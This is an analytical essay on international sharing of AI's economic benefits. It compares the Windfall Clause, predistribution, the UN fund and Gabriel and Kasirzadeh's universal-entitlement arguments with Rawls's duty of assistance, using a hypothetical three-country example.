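Their alternative is predistribution, which means spreading the ability to earn from AI before the gains concentrate. They suggest helping more people own shares in AI companies and steering AI towards uses such as education, health and farming. They would also pool computing power between countries, build public digital infrastructure, make new models work in more languages before release, and support tools that extend what workers can do. Klinova, in *The case for a global push on pro-development AI*, similarly argues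 for AI that communities in poorer countries help to build for their own needs. All three present these measures as a complement to redistribution.

Predistribution has roots in Rawls's domestic theory. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* uses the word as shorthand for putting into practice his ideal of a property-owning democracy, in which all citizens have access to capital. Rawls refused to apply that ideal between countries. But a burdened society may need training and infrastructure to become well-ordered, so his duty of assistance could support some of the same projects, though for a different reason and a limited time.

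### Sharing resources, access or profits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), written for GovAI, surveys the wider range of proposals and identifies three motivations for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the states that lead in AI. Self-determination here means a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own needs and values. Of the three motivations, it is the closest to the aim of Rawls's duty, which is to enable a society to manage its own affairs.

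One proposal is to share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and trained people. Governments could pool computing power much as European states pooled money for the CERN physics laboratory. But computing power is of limited use without people who know how to use it, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Sharing these resources more widely could also help people who want to build weapons, and leading states may not want to strengthen their competitors.

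Another proposal is to share access to finished systems through subsidies, lower prices or freely downloadable models. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. If companies charged less in those countries, people elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Users also need electricity, an internet connection and a suitable device, and wider access makes misuse easier.

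Sharing profits gives recipients the most freedom, since they can spend money on anything, but it also requires the most from donors. Companies have obligations to shareholders, and voters are often unwilling to fund foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues reported that it was planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors.

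Giving money also creates a problem inside the receiving country. Officials may misuse funds paid to the government, but if donors bypass the government, outsiders decide how to allocate resources there. This problem is worst in burdened societies, where institutions are weakest, and it supports Rawls's suspicion that "throwing funds" at them usually fails. Direct payments to individuals could still relieve poverty, but they would not train judges or set up a famine relief system.

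Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with AI tools for specific development goals, because both carry few security risks. They leave the larger schemes to international negotiation.

### Plans and institutions by late 2026

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published at Oxford in December, combines several of these ideas. It has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The third pillar limits sharing for reasons unrelated to a country's need. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) summarises more specific suggestions from an Oxford workshop, including public datasets and models that countries could adapt, and patent pools like those that widened access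 to medicines.

The Windfall Trust began with a more ambitious idea than its current work of policy research and advice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, describes the trust as a fund in which everyone born on earth would hold a share. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the trust, argues for a global dividend. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the trust promises tools to help governments prepare for economic disruption. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists a project by the trust on national working groups.

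The plans for sharing AI profits that have attracted political support in the United States would benefit Americans. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) describes a framework from President Trump and OpenAI under which AI companies would voluntarily give the federal government a stake of perhaps 1 to 5 percent. A public fund could pay citizens directly. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies' equity. The Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* notes that both approaches raise questions about inequality between countries.

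*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) argues that the country hosting an AI firm may not have the only legitimate claim on its profits, because those profits may depend on workers, data, public research and natural resources in many countries. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo similarly linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, at the UN in September 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Such a claim rests on contribution rather than need, so it would not lapse when a society became well-ordered. In Rawls's theory, it belongs with fair terms of trade rather than the duty of assistance.

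The same prime minister also backed a UN fund for AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for the fund in India in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion, about 0.6 percent of the windfall payment in the 2060 example. In his speech, published by the United Nations, he said it would build basic capacity in developing countries: skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Contributions would be voluntary. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several ways to raise the money, including bonds that allow spending before donations arrive and debt forgiveness for countries that commit to building AI capacity.

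The fund was still a proposal on 23 November 2026, when Guterres spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He told reporters that the General Assembly had proposed it, though Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) notes that he had proposed it to the Assembly himself. The fund will soon lose its main sponsor. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Participants at the summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

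Other efforts have gone a little further. In July, Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for building AI capacity. In October, Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026) reported that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were beginning to implement their own initiative, starting with five countries.

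### Whether markets already spread AI

These proposals may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, an objection Dennis and colleagues take seriously. In early 2025 they estimated that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 17 percent of monthly GDP per head in Ethiopia. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same performance would cost about 11 cents a month after two years, or 0.1 percent of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per head.

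AI use has also spread. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). The case for subsidising ordinary access is now fairly weak for people who are already online.

Lower prices don't help people who are offline. Dennis and colleagues estimate that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 percent of people were online in 2023, and one study there found that 47 percent were online in cities and 12 percent in the countryside. These figures are a few years old and have probably improved, but not as fast as prices have fallen.

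Access through a foreign company is also less secure than ownership. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 governments, warns that a few providers can restrict or withdraw access. And cheap access does not give anyone a share of the profits. A farmer in Ethiopia might get excellent advice for almost nothing while AI destroys the country's export jobs that depended on cheap labour.

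How much the objection matters therefore depends on the aim of sharing. If a society is burdened partly because it lacks technology, falling prices may remove that part of the burden but not the rest. Falling prices should reassure cosmopolitans much less, because the gap between the owners of AI firms and everyone else may still grow.

### Sharing as strategy

Some writers defend benefit-sharing without claiming it is a duty. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers why it might serve the United States. Offering money or monitored access could persuade other states to join a coalition on safe AI, or help secure an American lead that leaves more time for safety work. Dennis and colleagues add that a state promised a share of the benefits has less reason to race for them, but warn that sharing the technology itself could bring a lagging state close enough to join the race.

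These are sensible reasons for a government to share, and they may work better than appeals to justice, but they favour countries with something to offer in return. A burdened society with no AI industry and little diplomatic influence has the strongest claim under Rawls's duty but perhaps the least to bargain with. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare benefit-sharing to foreign aid as a form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, and fear that it will concentrate power further.

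Dennis and colleagues describe how sharing could become coercive. A leading state might restrict trade in a technology that markets would otherwise spread, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or a country might run its public services on a foreign AI system and then face a threat to cut off its access. Rawls allowed donors to attach conditions that protect human rights, but a threat of this kind would defeat the purpose of the duty of assistance. Jahangir and Hendrix quote a related warning about safety measures from Pakistan's foreign minister, who said in September 2026 that slowing AI development "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

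### How the schemes compare with Rawls's duty

| | Who owes | Who receives | What triggers it | What they give | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of assistance | Well-ordered peoples | Burdened societies | A society cannot sustain just or decent institutions | Advice, training, technology or money, as needed | When the society is well-ordered |
| Windfall Clause | Firms that sign | Undecided; global by default | Annual profit above 0.1 percent of GWP | Money | When profit falls below the threshold |
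| Predistribution | Mainly governments and AI firms | The public, including in poorer countries | The development of AI, before wealth concentrates | Shares, skills, computing power, infrastructure | No end point given |
| GovAI's three routes | Leading states, AI firms, international bodies | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Need, or the donor's interests | Resources, access or profits | No end point given |
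| UN fund | Nobody; donors volunteer | Developing countries | Donations | Skills, data, computing power | When donations stop |

Rawls's duty of assistance and the Windfall Clause differ most in what triggers them. The duty depends on the condition of the society that needs help, while the clause depends on the profits of the firm that pays. A burdened society gets nothing from the clause if no firm ever earns a windfall. If one firm earns a windfall for 50 years, payments could continue long after every society is well-ordered, because the clause's stopping point doesn't depend on whether anyone still needs the money.

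The UN fund is closer to Rawls's duty of assistance because it aims at a basic level of capacity, which a country can reach. However, this is a capacity to use AI, and a country could acquire it under a government that ignores human rights. The Oxford framework is harder to place because its pillars have different aims. Technology transfer could help a society become well-ordered, while redistribution of economic gains could continue afterwards.

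The Windfall Clause is compatible with Rawls's duty of assistance, because the clause is mainly a way to raise money and the duty is a rule about who needs help. A windfall fund could spend everything on burdened societies until no society was still burdened, or it could pay a permanent dividend to everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for both.

### Three countries

The following hypothetical case, which neither Rawls nor O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, applies these principles to show how much the choice matters. Suppose that in 2060 a foreign AI firm owes the $488.12 billion calculated above and the world has 10 billion people. Arda, Belmar and Corland have 20 million people each.

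Arda is burdened. It has no working courts, few trained officials and an average income of $1,500. Belmar is well-ordered but poor, with an average income of $3,000. Corland is well-ordered and had an average income of $20,000 when its citizens voted not to adopt AI. Its income has not changed since, while incomes in similar countries that adopted AI have doubled.

Under the duty of assistance, Arda can expect help with courts, officials and food relief for as long as necessary, along with AI tools where they would be useful. Belmar has passed the cut-off point, so it has a claim only to emergency aid and fair terms of trade. Corland gets nothing, like the pastoral country in Rawls's example.

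Under a global difference principle, the poor in both Arda and Belmar would benefit, and Belmar would keep its claim even though it is well governed. Corland would probably have to contribute, because it is much richer than both. It would receive money only if the rest of the world overtook it, and its vote against AI would not then weaken its claim.

The size of the windfall payment depends on the formula. An equal share per person would be about $49, or $976 million for each country. If the fund paid only the 2 billion people assumed to live in countries with average incomes below $5,000, Arda and Belmar would get about $4.9 billion each and Corland nothing. Both formulas pay Arda and Belmar the same amount, although only one of them can govern itself decently. The equal share also gives Corland almost $1 billion a year from a technology it turned down. That makes most sense if, as Iason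 Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2026, everyone is entitled to benefit from advanced technology, whatever their country needs or has chosen.

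## Gabriel's arguments, from justice within a society to a claim for everyone (2022 to 2026)

Four years before making that universal claim, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's principles for justice within a society to AI. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argued that AI systems now help to run a society's basic structure, so the principles that apply to that structure also apply to those systems.

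### AI within one society

Gabriel's examples include algorithms that help decide who gets parole, welfare or a loan. He thinks these systems meet both of Rawls's conditions for applying principles of distributive justice, because they profoundly affect people's life chances and also affect "background justice", the fair conditions that many separate choices would wear away over time if left uncorrected. For example, when a lender's algorithm labels someone a risk and the lender charges them more, they become more likely to default.

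The difference principle then requires a government to choose the automated system that does the most for the poorest, other things being equal. If one benefits system would raise the incomes of the poorest citizens by $200 a year and another by $500, choosing the first would be unjust, even though the poorest would gain from it. Gabriel also argues that firms may not build whatever they like and leave governments to redistribute the proceeds, because a system's design can harm people's standing and self-respect in ways that later payments do not repair.

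The essay does not discuss *The Law of Peoples* or distribution between nations, though a note cites an article by Miriam Ronzoni on background injustice in the global order. Extending the argument worldwide requires the further premise that people in different countries share a basic structure, which the spread of AI does not establish. If a Kenyan bank uses an American credit model, the model becomes part of Kenya's basic structure, and Gabriel's argument requires it to work for the poorest Kenyans. But the argument does not require Americans to share the model's profits with Kenya unless global trade and its rules also amount to a basic structure, which is an older dispute.

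### The Central Claim

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, July 2026) extended the argument to the whole world. Its Central Claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, which are those that transform many aspects of life and can create enormous value. An opportunity to benefit is not enough, because a child whose village has no electricity, for example, cannot use a free AI tutor.

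They begin with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died who might have been saved. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it for free.

The Central Claim allows inventors to earn more than other people and rules out only an exclusive right to benefit. It does not specify how much everyone else should get, beyond "something significant", and ordinary sales may satisfy it if prices do not keep too many people from buying. It is broader than Rawls's duty of assistance because it covers people in Corland, the well-ordered country that voted against AI, and has no cut-off point. But it is not always more demanding, since a cheap and useful AI service might satisfy it in Arda, the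 burdened society, where Rawls's duty would still require help with courts and food relief.

### Human rights

The argument from human rights starts with basic needs such as food, health care and schooling. If a technology is the only way to meet those needs, or the best feasible way, people who lack them have a claim to it. The clearest case is a medicine that can stop an epidemic. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for human rights, but they think this could change if AI becomes important to many more areas of life. The standard for a minimally decent life also depends partly on the technology of the time, so the content of these rights may expand.

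They also accept the main objection, that the argument is "capped" because nobody has a further claim once everyone's rights are met. The cap makes this the closest of their arguments to Rawls's, and a defender of the duty of assistance could accept most of it, although human rights belong to individuals and the duty of assistance aims at a society's institutions. The cap may also rise. If AI made most cancers curable, a right to health might come to include the cure, and countries that had met their citizens' rights would no longer do so.

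Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not make this comparison with the duty of assistance. They cite *The Law of Peoples* once, for the view that states have the main responsibility for human rights.

### Beneficence and birthplace

Duties of beneficence, or doing good for others, have no such cap. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh start from the premise that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice. Companies that develop AI can often do this by sharing its benefits. The premise is weaker than act consequentialism, which says that people must always do whatever has the best results and which many philosophers find too demanding.

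Building advanced AI is expensive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that what matters is the cost relative to the good it does. This reply loses much of the advantage of the weaker premise. Suppose sharing would cost a company $50 billion and bring people abroad $5 trillion in benefits. The cost is only 1 percent of the gain, but few people would call $50 billion a small sum, and requiring the company to pay because others gain so much more is close to consequentialism. The argument works better when sharing costs little in absolute terms, as with releasing a finished model that poses little danger. A defender of Rawls could accept it as a moral reason for firms to share, but not as a principle between peoples, because Rawls thought a people would never agree that gains to others can outweigh its own hardships.

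The argument from circumstances of birth resembles Beitz and Pogge's case. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and that more fortunate people therefore have a responsibility to help. Critics may agree that such inequality is unfair but deny that anyone has a duty to correct it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness carries great weight in everyday morality, and that their case does not rest on this argument alone. Neither answer would persuade someone who thinks duties of justice arise only within shared institutions.

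A defender of Rawls has to reject this argument, because it has no cut-off as long as birthplace affects people's prospects. It also has an odd result in Corland. The adults who voted against AI are poorer than they might have been because of their own choice, but their children had no vote. As the children grow up and the voters die, a growing share of the population would have a claim.

### Shared knowledge and the world economy

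Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the term "global tree of knowledge" for the stock of ideas that humanity has built up over millennia, together with the work that sustains it today. They argue that AI companies owe a fair return because they draw on both, from centuries-old logic to the labour of miners and teachers. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people generally need not pay for public benefits that simply come their way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, rather than receiving it passively.

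A harder question is whether everyone has contributed, including young children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone. This is a good reason for a universal payment, but it does not show that a person who contributed nothing has a right to one. Rewarding contribution also does not necessarily favour the poor. A Californian programmer whose code helped train a model has probably contributed more to it than a farmer in Arda, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that larger contributions may deserve larger returns. A claim based on contribution ends when contributors have had a fair return, however poor they still are, and a defender of Rawls could accept it as a matter of fair trade.

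Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's remaining argument is that principles of justice apply to the world economy, because it depends on cooperation, has rules backed by sanctions, and profoundly affects people who never chose to join it. They don't need to decide whether these principles include a global difference principle, because they think the present economy fails even weaker standards. Hunger affects 650 million people, and some trade rules protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer ones. They argue that those who profit from such rules, including AI companies, should use technology to offset the harm.

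The same objection applies here as with the WTO, that the remedy for an unfair rule is to change it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also favour reform, but hold that others must act when governments do not. This is reasonable as a temporary measure. If trade became fair, though, the argument would support no further sharing unless fairness required something like a global difference principle. Rawls also wanted to correct unjustified effects of international cooperation, so his defenders could accept the argument as long as it did not rely on such a principle.

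Applied to the three hypothetical countries, the five arguments give different results:

| Argument | Arda: burdened | Belmar: poor but well-ordered | Corland: richer, rejected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Strong claim | Claim where basic needs remain unmet | Probably none |
| Beneficence | Strong claim | Strong claim | Weaker claim, because extra income does less good |
| Circumstances of birth | Strong claim | Strong claim | Claim for people who had no vote |
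| Tree of knowledge | Depends on contribution | Depends on contribution | Depends on contribution |
| Global institutions | Claim if unfair rules harm it | Claim if unfair rules harm it | Claim if unfair rules harm it |

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe their arguments as an "overlapping consensus", Rawls's phrase for agreement among people who start from different beliefs. The consensus is convincing for Arda, but for the adults of Corland the case rests mainly on beneficence and past contributions, which are a much weaker basis for a universal entitlement.

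### When states fail to act

Rawls assigned the duty of assistance to peoples, acting through their governments. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think responsibility for human rights and global fairness can pass to "technologists", their term for anyone with power over how a technology is built, funded or used. On one view of human rights, each state is responsible for its own residents, and if it fails, the duty passes to richer nations or to whoever is most able to help. On another view, everyone has the duty from the start. Each should do a fair share and may have to do more when others do nothing.

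This reasoning is persuasive when one company has the only effective medicine in an epidemic. It is less persuasive for poverty in general, because rich governments can help too, and they can tax AI companies to pay for it. If duties pass to whoever is most able to help, they should usually pass to those governments first. Most rich governments give less aid than they have promised, but they still have that duty, and companies that step in may make it easier for governments to go on doing little.

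The duty that passes to a company is also smaller than the one the state failed to fulfil. An AI firm can supply a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis, but it cannot appoint judges or make a government answer to its citizens. If it tries to do too much, it may weaken the society it is helping. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) reports that large technology firms in poorer countries have come to control access to data about development and can steer projects towards their own interests. Rawls wanted assistance to leave a people in charge of its own affairs, so it would be safer for the receiving country to have a say in the terms on which companies help.

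### Technology, money and political culture

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology has advantages over foreign aid, which often comes with conditions and distortions, and over institutional reform, which can take decades. Their main evidence is the mobile phone, which has supported livelihoods, education and public health in low-income countries. They do not claim that technology is always the best remedy, and they say institutional reform still matters. But their comparison with money is too favourable to technology, because cash paid directly to a poor family avoids many of the problems of foreign aid, and the family can use it to buy a phone.

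Rawls's view of political culture provides a stricter test, because if money achieves little in a badly governed society, technology might fail there for the same reason. Phones are some evidence that technology can at least relieve hardship in such a society, since a fisherman can use one to find the best price for his catch whether or not the courts work.

AI seems to need more support than a phone. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI works best where infrastructure is reliable, education is good and institutions are strong, and warns that importing AI tools is not enough. The Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) reports that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access. The Bank sees more promise in "small AI", cheap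 tools that can give advice by text message or voice call on a basic phone. These could help people in a burdened society before its institutions improve. But good evidence is scarce. The Bank reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

Better services would not necessarily make a government decent. AI that improves tax collection or surveillance makes a state more effective, whether that state serves its citizens or oppresses them. Rawls's doubts about money apply to technology here too.

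### Capabilities and international law

Sahebi and Formosa classify Gabriel's 2022 essay as a work on domestic justice and look instead at poorer countries. They use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that people need for a life of dignity, including bodily health and control over one's environment. In her view, justice requires that everyone reach a minimum level of each.

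Much of their evidence concerns harm done in producing AI. Workers in Kenya, for example, earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT safer. Sahebi and Formosa argue that such work, along with pollution and conflict around mines, makes it harder for people who are already poor to reach the thresholds. They acknowledge that the thresholds are hard to define, and they do not measure whether AI leaves more people below them once its benefits are counted.

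A threshold resembles Rawls's cut-off point but applies to each person, so a family in Belmar could fall below it even though Belmar is well-ordered. Nussbaum also proposes principles for global institutions, including that rich nations should give a substantial part of their GDP to poorer ones and that multinational companies should promote capabilities where they operate. Sahebi and Formosa's proposals include checking before deployment how AI systems affect capabilities, and enforcing global standards for wages and safety. Such standards have no cut-off point, and a defender of Rawls has no reason to want one, because a company should not endanger its workers even in a well-ordered country.

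Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, base the case for sharing on international law as well as philosophy. They argue that the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights makes closing the gap in AI a duty of cooperation, not charity. Article 15 recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of science, and Article 2(1) commits states to realise the Covenant's rights progressively, including through international assistance. Effoduh and colleagues propose four tests: who receives the benefits of AI, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain capacity of their own, which is the test closest to Rawls's aim.

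Many governments have already accepted the treaty, which is an advantage of the legal argument. But the treaty binds states rather than companies, and the United States, where many leading AI firms are based, has signed but not ratified it. The rights it lists, which include paid holidays, also go well beyond what Rawls thought a decent society needs, so a duty to help realise all of them could last long after his cut-off point.

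### Whether AI is reversing poorer countries' gains

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh support their argument about the world economy by citing the economists Korinek and Stiglitz. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the two argued that AI could reverse the gains poorer countries have made from world trade over the past half-century. Many of these countries depend on cheap labour and natural resources. AI may reduce the need for both, and a few dominant firms in powerful countries may serve the whole world.

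One of their models shows how a country can lose while the world as a whole grows richer. Advanced economies combine skilled labour, L, with imported natural resources, N, to produce world output, Y:

Y = L^γ × N^(1 − γ)

In competitive markets, skilled workers receive a share γ of output and resource exporters receive the rest. If output is 100 and γ is 0.8, exporters earn 20. If a new technology then raises output by half, to 150, and raises γ to 0.9, exporters earn 15, a quarter less than before.

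A government could tax the winners within its own country and compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system exists for doing this across borders. They recommend reforms to global rules on tax, competition and intellectual property. Their warning matters even to someone who accepts Rawls's cut-off point, because a well-ordered country that lost enough income might no longer be able to meet its people's basic needs.

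The evidence so far does not show a general reversal. In August 2026 the World Bank estimated that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. The Bank also estimated that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries significantly more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. It found that employment in developing countries had risen in the sectors most exposed to AI.

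But these figures don't fully test the warning, because they mostly concern AI's effect on jobs inside each country. In the model, exporters lose income because buyers abroad need less of what they sell. The World Bank's findings on South Asia come closer to testing this, since generative AI is reshaping jobs there especially in firms with global connections.

Poorer countries could also fall behind simply by gaining less from AI. The World Bank expects AI, at current levels of adoption, to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones. In most Sub-Saharan African countries, fewer than 10 percent of working-age people use AI, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).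 The UN Development Programme has warned of a "great divergence" between nations, the Khaleej Times reports in *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025).

Middle-income countries, however, accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, so the sharpest divide may open between the poorest countries and everyone else. Much also depends on whether AI spreads from office work to manual work, where many poorer countries still have their main advantage.
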